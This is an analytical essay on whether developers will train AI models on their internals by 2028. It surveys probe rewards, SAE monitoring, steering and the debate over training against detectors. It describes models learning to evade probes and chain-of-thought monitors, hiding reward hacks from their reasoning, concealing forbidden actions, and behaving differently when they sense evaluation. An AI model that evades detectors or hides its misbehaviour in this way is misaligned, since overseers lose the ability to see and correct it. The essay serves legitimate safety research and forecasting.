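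Goodfire also suggests pausing runs to stop hacks in progress. Whether this would keep the probe out of the weight update depends on what happens after the pause. If a training system automatically stopped a flagged attempt and gave it a reward of zero, the probe would have changed the reward, and the model would learn to avoid whatever triggered the probe. If the system discarded the attempt, the probe would be selecting the training data. This would be a human decision in the sense used here only if a person examined the attempt and changed something about the run as a whole. These interventions are still proposals, and Goodfire is studying how far they reduce reward hacking.

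### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Goodfire now has an arrangement to do this kind of work for OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The others are the AI evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals with the company's own software. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This role differs from an outside auditor's, and Mowshowitz comments that it looks much like contract work.

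OpenAI says that assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the access OpenAI had promised. This criticism matters less for whether model internals will influence training than for how much outsiders can verify, since OpenAI's own researchers will act on Goodfire's findings.

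The announcement doesn't specify what those researchers will do. "Safety improvements" could mean repairing an environment or adding a probe to the reward, which Goodfire has already tried in its work on hallucination. The arrangement is good evidence that OpenAI wants people to read internals during training, but it is no evidence that OpenAI trains on them.

### Anthropic's current priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team is moving in the same direction. The team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December). Its main applied aims are to monitor misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

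One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how they think. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators need to know why models act as they do, given the recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

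Lindsey wants to catch misbehaviour during training as well as after release, and to predict how training will affect alignment. None of these aims requires activations to enter the weight update, so by 2028 both companies could routinely read internals during training without changing the objectives their models learn from.

Developers also read internals for purposes other than training. In the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from behavioural tests, and a judge model scored the investigator's findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Such a figure can affect how much people trust the tests or whether they release the model, but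 it counts as influencing training only if somebody also uses it to change the training.

### Use, denial and silence about released models

Forecasters have to rely largely on developers' disclosures to know whether released models were trained on internals. In their documents, developers can report such training, deny it or not mention it, and these are different kinds of evidence.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that people acted on SAE readings but that the readings were never a direct training signal. The denial is valuable because it is explicit, but it is narrow. It concerns feature activations, and Anthropic makes it while describing one monitoring system. Anthropic doesn't mention probes, persona vectors added to the forward pass, or internals used to filter data before training. The denial also covers only direct use, and Anthropic acknowledges indirect influence in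 the same sentence.

It also applies to only one model, from April 2026, which Anthropic did not make generally available. A resolver could not use it to settle a question about another model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, or count it as evidence about a released model if the criteria required general availability.

A developer's denial covers only what the developer knows, and training signals sometimes affect parts of a model by accident. In the same system card, Anthropic discloses an incident that may have inadvertently influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning. A similar mistake involving internals is conceivable, especially if one team's monitor shares software with another team's reward.

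Accounts of post-training that don't mention whether developers used model internals, such as the brief ones for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro, are harder to interpret. The omission would be stronger evidence against such use in a document that lists every source of reward. Published demonstrations such as Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* don't show how those three models were trained.

Resolution criteria should state what happens when a developer discloses nothing. If silence counts as "no", the question will partly measure secrecy, because a developer could adopt a method widely without affecting the result. If silence leaves the question unresolved, forecasters may never get an answer. A compromise would be to accept statements from named employees or outside assessors as well as system cards. Goodfire's publications about its work at OpenAI could then count if they identify the model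 and explain how OpenAI used the findings.

### The four facts for human decisions

Developers take the readings from the model being trained or from snapshots of it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted the SAE to one snapshot, so the SAE may become less accurate as training changes the model.

What developers learn from a model's internals affects training through a person's decision about the run. That decision often changes the data, the environment or the reward, but no reading of the internals on an individual response determines how the weights change.

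Within a stage of training, the weight updates do not optimize the model against the detector that reads its internals. Over many stages, repairs guided by the same detector can gradually favor models that evade it, as repeated filtering does.

The deployed model uses the weights produced by the changed training and needs no SAE or probe. A developer can keep the detector as a monitor after release. It still needs a new test, but the developer has less reason to distrust it than if the model had been trained against it. The training can be preference optimisation, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the monitoring does not change the form of its objective.

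## The dispute over training on internals

Anthropic kept feature activations out of the training signal for Claude Mythos Preview, and many AI safety researchers think developers should never train on model internals. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) argues instead that developers should use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach it calls intentional design. The essay drew strong criticism. The dispute matters to a forecast because it could affect how many developers train on internals and how many of them admit it.

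### Choosing what to learn from an example

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. Goodfire proposes checking what each example is about to change in the model during training, and intervening before the change happens.

In Goodfire's example, a model trains on texts that solve simple maths problems in pirate speech. It gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire measures how far the training gradient lines up with each SAE feature:

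$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(h_t)\,\big(W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\cdot\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_i(h_t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$, and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the feature's direction. If $c_i$ is negative, strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. Training on the pirate text strengthens features for maths and pirate speech, and also features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".

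Suppose a user complains about the pirate talk. The system would match the complaint to the features' labels, discard the matching changes and keep the rest. It could also reverse the matching changes, so that training on pirate texts would make the model avoid talking like a pirate. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a constitution would choose which changes to keep, discard or reverse for every example.

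Training with a detector penalty reinforces anything that lowers the penalty, including ways of evading the detector. Intentional design selects among the changes that training on the data would already produce, and adds no such penalty.

Selection can still go wrong, as a simplified picture shows. Suppose a model can produce pirate speech through a labelled direction, with strength $a$, or through an unlabelled one, with strength $b$, and the text fits best when they add up to 10:

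$$\mathcal{L} = (a + b - 10)^2$$

Starting from zero, ordinary training raises both to 5. If the developer deletes the gradient along the labelled direction, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ rises to 10. The model talks like a pirate as much as it would after ordinary training, but the labelled feature no longer shows it. Goodfire reports that simply deleting the gradient fails in this way because the model finds another way to express the concept. If a steering vector supplies the 10 during training instead, the loss is already zero, so $a$ and $b$ both stay at 0. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, which computes the gradients, and names preventative steering and CAFT among its inspirations.

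The experimental evidence for this picture is mixed. Blocking gradients along chosen directions didn't protect the unsteered model that Grant and colleagues trained, but it recovered most of the benefit in one of the CAFT experiments.

Critics replied to Goodfire that choosing among components is safe only if the developer can identify and correctly interpret all of them, which current tools are far from able to do. Otherwise the pressure moves into the components that nobody understands, as it moves into $b$ here. But this objection applies only if some pressure remains after the intervention. Steering can remove the pressure in the simplified picture, though it's an open question how often it can do so for complicated traits. Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

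Goodfire also sets itself some limits. It accepts that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe, and points to its hallucination work, where the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the model. It proposes to use some interpretability tools for training and others for testing, and says any such solution would need extensive testing "before being allowed anywhere near a frontier training run". These limits are statements of intent and don't bind a customer. Goodfire's later arrangement with OpenAI brings its researchers close to frontier training runs.

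### The argument for training only on outputs

The best-known statement of the objection is older than Goodfire's essay. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the forbidden technique is training an AI with interpretability tools. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers need detectors to find out whether a model is misbehaving.
2. Training against a detector teaches the model to evade it, so the detector stops working where it matters most.
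3. Developers should therefore train only on the model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on what a detector reports about that process.

The evidence for this came from written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check an OpenAI model's reasoning for signs of reward hacking. When they added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the results improved at first. With more training, the model learned to keep hacking while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

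Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect pressure. Even if no gradients flow through a detector, a developer who acts on its findings still selects for models that it doesn't flag. Baker and colleagues concede that repairing an environment after a monitor flags a hack could have a slight effect of this kind, though they had found no evidence of it. On this view, even Anthropic's repairs during the training of Mythos Preview made the detector slightly less useful. Mowshowitz thinks such pressure should be used sparingly, so this part of the argument is about how much is acceptable.

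Mowshowitz also expects little benefit from updating the monitor during training. Libon and colleagues' results are evidence against this view for probes, at least for familiar kinds of dishonesty.

Training only on outputs doesn't fully protect a detector either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model can learn to hide misbehaviour in its reasoning even if the monitor used in training sees only the output. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Probes can have a similar problem, because activations sometimes drift even when training doesn't penalise them. A developer therefore has to retest a detector after any substantial training, which weakens the case for treating outputs as uniquely safe to train on.

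### Why Nanda thinks the research is reasonable

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on the coding experiments with Wong and Engels, answered Goodfire's critics the same month. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether training methods that use model internals would help or harm, and that only research can settle the question. He doesn't claim that developers should use these methods on their leading models.

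Nanda disputes the second premise as a general rule. All training, including training on outputs, rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want. Whether a particular measure stays accurate once a model is trained on it is an empirical question, so forbidding internals while allowing outputs holds internals to a stricter standard without justification. Internals might also help specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed.

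One commenter on the post replied that the order of the checks justifies the stricter standard. A developer who trains on behaviour can look for hidden problems in the written reasoning, and then in the activations. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no deeper level left to check. Nanda answered that internals include many signals, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

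Nanda also doubted the first premise, writing that no existing lie detector was trustworthy and that developers' use of internals to test models was still experimental. The premise is stronger now that Anthropic uses interpretability tools to monitor training and assess finished models.

The most useful part of the exchange for forecasting is about engineering. Nanda expected little use of internals in frontier training soon, because developers have highly optimised training systems and avoid complicating them without a large gain. A commenter objected that a developer could run a probe on the activations and use its output in the reward. Nanda agreed that this version would be only "fairly annoying", because the developer would have to run the probe while the model generates text or process the finished text a second time. Methods that pass gradients through a probe or retrain it during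 the run would be harder. A further reply estimated that the simple version would take at most a few days to build, and called retraining manageable too.

Google already runs probes on incoming prompts in the public versions of Gemini, so computing probe scores at scale is feasible. Engineering difficulty is therefore a weak reason to expect that no one will use probe scores as rewards by 2028. It is a better reason to expect fewer methods that change the loss or the forward pass.

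### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts that Mowshowitz's argument applies to language models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that it need not apply to every kind of learning system, and gives the human brain as a counterexample. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to particular beliefs. In effect, the brain is trained on a reading of its own internals, yet people don't learn to stop knowing that their friends suffer.

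The explanation Byrnes offers is that the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, a plan's appeal is a linear function of the beliefs $b$ about it:

$$V = w\cdot b$$

Prediction errors change the network that produces $b$, while rewards change only $w$. A detector can therefore read $b$ and influence the reward without any gradient from the reward flowing back into $b$ and making the beliefs harder to read. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights produce both the plans and the activations that the detector reads.

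Byrnes limited this claim in a footnote added a few days later. If the system can form two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector, and it happens to carry out the other, it gets more reward and becomes more likely to repeat that plan. In the terms of Taufeeque and colleagues, separating beliefs from desires guards against obfuscated activations but not obfuscated policies. Byrnes still considers the design more promising than the ordinary one, because the reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the system would not otherwise have formed.

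A commenter suggested imitating this in neural networks with gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen weights, but it isn't clear that a network has suitable weights to choose. Goodfire breaks the same link more crudely by running the probe on a frozen copy of the network, which the reward can't change. The drawback is that the probe then reads how the copy represents the text, not what the trained model represents while writing it.

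### When hiding costs more than behaving

Others who reject a blanket ban argue that the harm depends on how robust the detected features are compared with the misbehaviour. Suppose giving up a behaviour costs the model $k$ in reward, while hiding it from the detector costs $e$, because the model also needs the detected information for its work and performs worse if it encodes it differently. If training finds the cheapest solution, the behaviour disappears when

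$$k < e$$

and otherwise the model hides it. This makes the second premise true in some cases and false in others.

When the Qwen team trained models not to switch languages, $k$ was close to zero because the training text was already in the right language. $k$ is much larger for a coding hack that always passes tests an honest attempt would usually fail. Avoiding shutdown would be a hard case for a simple probe, because many different goals could give a model strong reasons to learn it. Nanda makes a similar comparison and expects internals to help most where acceptable behavior would fit the training data equally well.

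The inequality does not account for how long training takes to find each solution. Mowshowitz notes that a model trained against a monitor tends to learn honest behaviour first, because fooling the monitor is harder to learn even if it earns more reward. Short experiments can therefore look better than long ones, as happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu passed gradients through their monitors.

Developers also have no established way to measure $e$ for deception in a large model before training it. A developer who relies on this argument needs a specific reason to think the model can't do its work while hiding the feature, and few published methods come with one.

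### Whether a held-out detector answers the objection

Goodfire partly accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a developer can train on one detector and test with another. Training tools have to use little enough compute to run on every example, so Goodfire suggests SAEs and similar methods for training. It would reserve slower tools, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model's internals, for a thorough test before release. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument, in which developers divide all their measures of good behaviour between training and evaluation.

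The value of a held-out detector depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Suppose it normally catches 90% of deceptive answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it will also catch 90% of the deceptive answers that the first one misses. If both rely on much the same direction in the activations, it may catch almost none of them. The developer therefore needs to measure the held-out detector's catch rate on deceptive answers that the first one misses, which requires known examples of such answers.

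Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent information, so training could defeat several of them at once. The company is more optimistic about activation oracles, which can express more complicated relationships, but Nanda lists as an open question whether training against a probe would break them. In Wehner and Fritz's experiments, held-out probes kept working, but they were similar probes for toxicity in one small model.

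A held-out detector would also become less reliable, as a data filter does, if developers repeatedly tested a model against it and retrained the model in response. Held-out detectors show that training on some internals need not destroy every internal test, but developers don't yet have good reason to trust the remaining tests to detect deception.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different safeguard. The developer would train on internals only at the end, with no capability training afterwards. They would run the safety evaluations on the version from before that stage and make that version as available as the final one. This keeps the detectors intact for the model they test, but the final stage gets no credit in the safety case.

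### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the main results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

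If hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional hacking, since hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway.

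The penalty applied to text, not activations. A model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, but it may be unable to carry out a hack without representing it internally, so $e$ could be much higher for activations. The result applies more directly to probes that read a frozen copy of the model, because their scores also depend only on the text. For probes on the live model, it mainly confirms that an ordinary reward, with no gradient through the detector, can teach a model to evade detection.

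Cases of accidental training on models' reasoning suggest that a policy against training on something doesn't reliably prevent it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to training signals, and one error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found that a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that a model could have learned to stop mentioning a rare misaligned goal without any change in its overall monitorability score. Similar accidents could happen with activations if developers start routinely computing probe scores during training.

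### Less adoption or less disclosure

Developers have a written norm for reasoning text but no equally clear one for activations. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, treats monitoring of reasoning as one of several layers of defence. It recommends that developers publish tests of how monitorable their models are and, all else equal, prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

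Competition already puts pressure on this norm. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

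As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers could become more or less willing to train on internals. Detectors that read internals become more valuable for testing, which is a reason not to risk spoiling them by using them in training. But graders that read text also miss more misbehaviour, which makes a reward based on internals more useful. One commenter on Nanda's post expected developers to adopt any technique that brings a significant benefit unless somebody first proves that it causes obfuscation.

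The norm could also change which methods developers choose. A probe penalty is the most obvious violation, while filtering data, steering during training and repairing environments draw less criticism. A developer could use internals extensively in the last three ways and still truthfully deny training on a detector's score.

A norm can also reduce disclosure while adoption continues. A developer that expects criticism for a probe reward may describe it only as an additional reward signal, or not mention it at all. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all disclosed embarrassing accidents with written reasoning, which counts against assuming that developers will hide such things. But the public learns only of accidents that somebody noticed and chose to report, and a company may be less willing to disclose a deliberate method that gives it a commercial advantage.

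Suppose that without the norm there is a 30% chance that a leading developer will train on internals by 2028, and an 80% chance that it will disclose this if it does. If the question resolves yes only on disclosure, the chance of a yes is 24%. That chance falls to 12% whether the norm halves adoption or halves disclosure, so a forecaster who sees the question resolve no can't tell which happened. Given a no, the chance that the developer was training on internals anyway is about 3% if the norm halved adoption and about 20% if it halved disclosure.

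## Four counting rules applied to the cases

Forecasters could disagree about whether alignment had shifted to model internals even if developers disclosed every detail of their training. The four rules below are proposed ways to interpret this ambiguous question, not shared standards. Each rule applies to the post-training of one model.

- The replacement rule counts an internals-based method only if it takes the place of preference optimisation. The developer must have dropped preference optimisation from the whole of post-training, and the internals-based method must do the job instead.
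- The update rule counts a method if a quantity read from activations, or added to them, enters the calculation that changes the weights. It can enter through the reward, the loss or an altered forward pass.
- The any-use rule counts a method if internals informed any step of training, including the selection of data and people's decisions about the run.
- The main-cause rule counts a method by how much of the final behaviour it accounts for. Somebody measures this by repeating the training without the method. A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold, and words like "mainly" and "dominated" suggest more than half.

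### Reward models, other models' internals and failed methods

These rules leave three choices open, and each choice can change a verdict.

Ordinary reward models should not count, although a commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* rightly calls one with a linear final layer basically a probe. A workable rule excludes any scorer that predicts only overall preference and whose score depends only on the prompt and the response. This rule also excludes SparseRM, which predicts preferences from a frozen copy of the model. RLFR counts because its probes measure specific properties, such as whether a claim is false. R2M counts because its score also depends on the policy's activations, which change during training.

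The internals of an unrelated model should not count either, because another network that reads the same text is just a text classifier. Movva and colleagues, for example, swapped the LMArena labels that their refusal feature had marked and recalculated the ratings of 30 chatbots, 16 of which moved by at least 50 points. Without this limit, a developer who merely chose between two checkpoints using the adjusted ratings would count as having used internals, even though the features came from a commercial text-embedding model.

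The limit should allow the model under training and its earlier or frozen copies, but not smaller related models with different weights. One drawback is that a developer could keep RLFR from being counted by running its probes on a different model. Distillation needs a separate provision, because a developer can train a specialist model with probe rewards and then distil it into a general model without running probes on the general model. The specialist's training should still count because it is a stage in making the released product.

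A method that produced obfuscation should count as adopted under the replacement, update and any-use rules, because those rules concern what developers do, not whether it works. Excluding failures would require a resolver to find out whether obfuscation had occurred, which is hard because the detector no longer picks up the behaviour. An answer could also change years later, when someone found the problem. The drawback is that a question could resolve yes because many developers had adopted a method that fails, so forecasters who care about success should ask about it separately.

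The main-cause rule is different because it depends on measured results, and the detector used in training can't supply them. Suppose that detector is a probe, and the rate of deceptive answers falls from 30% to 2% when measured with it but only to 28% when measured independently. Forecasters should credit the method with a fall of 2 percentage points, not 28.

No rule should count accidents as adoption. According to Redwood Research, about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning leaked into the reward. If probe scores leaked in the same way, the bug could satisfy the literal wording of the update rule even though no one chose the method.

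### The cases side by side

In the table, "live" means the model under training and "copy" means an earlier or frozen version of it. The main-cause column covers only the behaviour each method targets in published experiments, compared with similar training without the method.

| Case | Whose activations | Entry point | Does training push on the reading? | What remains in use | Replacement | Update | Any-use | Main-cause |
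|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe in the reward | Live | Reward | Yes, down | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some tests |
| Deception probe in the loss | Live | Loss | Yes, down, with gradients | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Mixed results |
| RLFR | Copy in training, live in use | Reward and data | Yes, up, through the text | New weights, plus probes for most of the effect | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the order |
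| SparseRM | Copy | Data | No | New weights | No | No | No | No |
| R2M | Live | Reward | Yes, up | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Preventative steering | Copy | Forward pass | Not through a score | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some traits |
| Filtering preference pairs with a probe | Copy | Data | No | New weights | No | No | Yes | Yes, for one failure |
| Relabelling with an SAE on text embeddings | Unrelated model | Data | No | Reward model only | No | No | No | No chatbot tested |
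| SAERL | Copy or small relatives | Data | No | New weights | No | No | Only for the 1.5B model | Unlikely |
| SAE penalty on language switching | Live | Loss | Yes, down, with gradients | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Steered examples of repetition | Live | Forward pass, while writing | No | New weights | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, for repetition |
| Safety-data synthesis | Copy | Data | No | New weights | No | No | Yes | Not shown |
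| FPO | Live and copy | Loss | Yes, towards starting values | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| FSRL | Model with frozen weights | Forward pass | The adapter sets the features | Original weights, adapter, SAE | No | Yes | Yes | Inseparable from preferences |
| DSPA | Copy | Forward pass, in use only | No weight updates | Original weights, SAEs, table | Arguably yes | No | No | Yes, where it helped |
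| People acting on SAE readings | Live or snapshots | Human decision | No | New weights | No | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Intentional design | Live | Forward pass or gradient | Designed to avoid it | New weights | No | Yes | Yes | Little tested |
| Ordinary reward model | Separate network | Reward | Yes, up | New weights | No | No | No | Does not apply |

A yes in the table classifies a method, whether or not anyone has used it on a released model. In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues wrote that preventative steering was not commonly part of production post-training. The clearest use that a leading developer has reported is the monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, where people acted on SAE readings. This monitoring counts only under the any-use rule.

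A resolver can't give a single verdict on a whole toolkit or company. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, contains a loss term, steered examples and synthetic data, and the update rule treats each differently. The resolver has to know which of them a given training run used.

### Waiting for preference training to disappear

People who talk about a shift between paradigms usually mean something like the replacement rule. Most people who read in a headline that developers had moved from preference training to model internals would expect preference training to be gone, or nearly so. The rule also makes it easy to resolve a forecast as "no", because one sentence in a system card about human preference data is enough, and developers do publish such sentences.

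Under this rule, the answer can almost never be yes while any preference optimisation remains. A developer could use internals to teach honesty, reduce hallucination and prevent sycophancy, then run a short round of DPO to improve the model's tone, and still be counted the same as a developer that had never trained a probe. The count would leave out nearly all the change that a forecaster might want to know about.

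Applying the rule to all of post-training also matters. RLFR would pass if the rule covered only its own stage, but nobody has shown that it could replace the earlier post-training. If developers stopped using preference optimisation, that alone wouldn't justify a yes, because they might have replaced it with verifiable rewards or distillation.

DSPA shows that the rules don't form a scale from strict to loose. It arguably passes the strictest, the replacement rule, because it takes the place of DPO by learning from preference pairs without updating any weights. It fails the loosest because it has no training step for internals to inform. If "preference optimisation" included any use of preference data, DSPA would fail the replacement rule too. A question about how developers align models, rather than how they train them, would need to mention methods that act only when the model is in use.

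### The boundary of the update rule

The update rule has the advantage that an auditor could check it by reading the training code. The auditor would look for a probe score in the reward, a term computed from activations in the loss, or a vector added to the forward pass, and would not need to estimate how much any of these mattered.

The update rule is also close to how researchers talk about the subject. Nanda defines the use of interpretability in training as "anything involving the use of model internals in training", which sounds like the any-use rule. But the examples that follow are a probe in the loss, a probe in the reward, steering or ablation during training, and versions of these with regular retraining. They don't include data filtering, so they fit the update rule better than the definition does.

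Leaving out data filtering is hard to defend on technical grounds. Bhalla and colleagues treat filtering, steering and reward shaping as different ways to do one thing. They begin with the best policy for a given reward and suppose that the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts:

$$\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \log\pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c_i(x,y)$ is a classifier's score for how strongly the answer expresses concept $i$, and $K(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. The sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but real concepts often aren't.

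Suppose one of the concepts is flattery, which people reward without meaning to. Reward shaping subtracts the flattery term, steering towards flattery during training supplies that term in advance, and filtering removes the examples that teach it. All three are meant to cancel the same term, but only reward shaping and steering count under the update rule.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods together with inoculation prompting. They altered the training data for 5% of prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits, including overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially. Filtering individual tokens worked less reliably on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness than on the goblin habit, which depends on particular words. The update rule counts two of the four methods and the any-use rule counts three, but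 neither counts inoculation prompting because it needs no model internals.

The boundary can even depend on how a developer describes a single calculation. Write the training loss as a weighted sum over examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

Deleting example $i$ from the dataset removes the same contribution to the gradient as setting its weight $w_i$ to zero. If a probe's output determined which examples to drop, the same method could therefore be described as using the probe to select data or to modify the loss. The sensible convention is to treat weights fixed before training as data selection, regardless of how the code implements them.

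The steered examples of repetition also need a convention. The update rule should count the steering vector if it is still present when the algorithm computes the gradient, but not if it was used only to generate the training example.

The update rule can also count too much. A penalty on activations with a weight of one in a million satisfies the rule even if it changes nothing. So does the load-balancing loss often used to train mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. This loss spreads tokens evenly across those parts. It depends on internals because the model computes its routing scores from activations, but it has nothing to do with alignment. Requiring the quantity to target a stated behaviour would exclude load balancing, but not an ineffective penalty on deception.

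### Influence that may already exist

The any-use rule avoids these boundary problems by counting model internals wherever they enter training, and it includes some of the larger effects. Goodfire's probe filter cut harmful responses by more than half, while FPO barely improved on DPO. The update rule excludes the filter and counts FPO, which seems backwards if the aim is to know whether interpretability changes how models turn out.

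But Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview may already settle a question that uses this rule, unless the question requires general availability or use by several developers. If it does settle the question, a forecast for 2028 would mostly test whether the forecaster had read the card.

The rule also has no obvious limit. *Qwen-Scope* proposes using SAE features to find redundant questions in a benchmark and to compare what different benchmarks test. If a team shortened its tests this way and used the results to decide when to stop a training run, internals would have informed a decision about training, but few people would call the finished model internals-aligned.

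A yes is also easier to prove than a no, because one documented example is enough, while a no would require showing that nobody on a large team ever changed something because of what they saw in a model's activations. A stricter version of the rule would require the developer to name such a change. This would give a resolver something to look for, but it would also make the answer depend more on disclosure.

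### Dividing the credit

If a question asks what "dominated" a model's alignment, only the main-cause rule tests for that directly. It ignores trivial loss terms and can count a data filter as the main cause as readily as a reward. It can also classify a hybrid as mostly one method or mostly the other.

Published research sometimes includes the comparison this rule requires. *Steering RL Training*, a post about the coding environment that Wong and colleagues also used, reports that Qwen3-4B hacked its tests in about 79% of answers after ordinary training and in 0% after training with a probe penalty. Goodfire likewise repeated DPO on the original and the filtered data.

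Such comparisons are rarer for leading models because developers seldom publish training runs that leave a method out. Each run would mean paying for a version that nobody intends to use. Outsiders can sometimes make the comparison themselves if a developer releases enough material. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes how the open OLMo release made Goodfire's work possible. Outsiders could not do the same for a closed model without the developer's cooperation.

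Even with every run available, the answer can depend on the order in which somebody adds the methods. Consider a developer that measures harmful responses after four versions of training. The numbers are invented:

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 20% |
| Preference training only | 6% |
| Internals-based method only | 12% |
| Both | 4% |

Together the two methods reduce the rate of harmful responses from 20% to 4%, a fall of 16 points. If preference training comes first, the rate falls to 6%, and adding the internals-based method removes only 2 more points. If the internals-based method comes first, it lowers the rate to 12%, a fall of 8 points. The same four measurements can therefore credit the internals-based method with either an eighth or half of the total reduction, depending on the order.

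The difference arises because the methods overlap. Preference training is needed to remove 8 of the points, the internals-based method is needed for 2, and either could remove the other 6. The data don't determine which method should get credit for those 6. The Shapley value, a common compromise from game theory, averages over both orders and gives 5 points to the internals-based method and 11 to preference training. This split is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't establish how much each method caused.

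The choice of scale matters too. The example so far subtracts percentages. Somebody could instead ask by what factor each method reduces harm, and take logarithms so that the contributions add up:

$$\frac{\ln(6/4)}{\ln(20/4)} \approx 25\%, \qquad \frac{\ln(20/12)}{\ln(20/4)} \approx 32\%$$

On this scale, the internals-based method accounts for 25% of the reduction if it comes last and 32% if it comes first. The order now matters much less, and the method no longer accounts for half of the reduction in either case.

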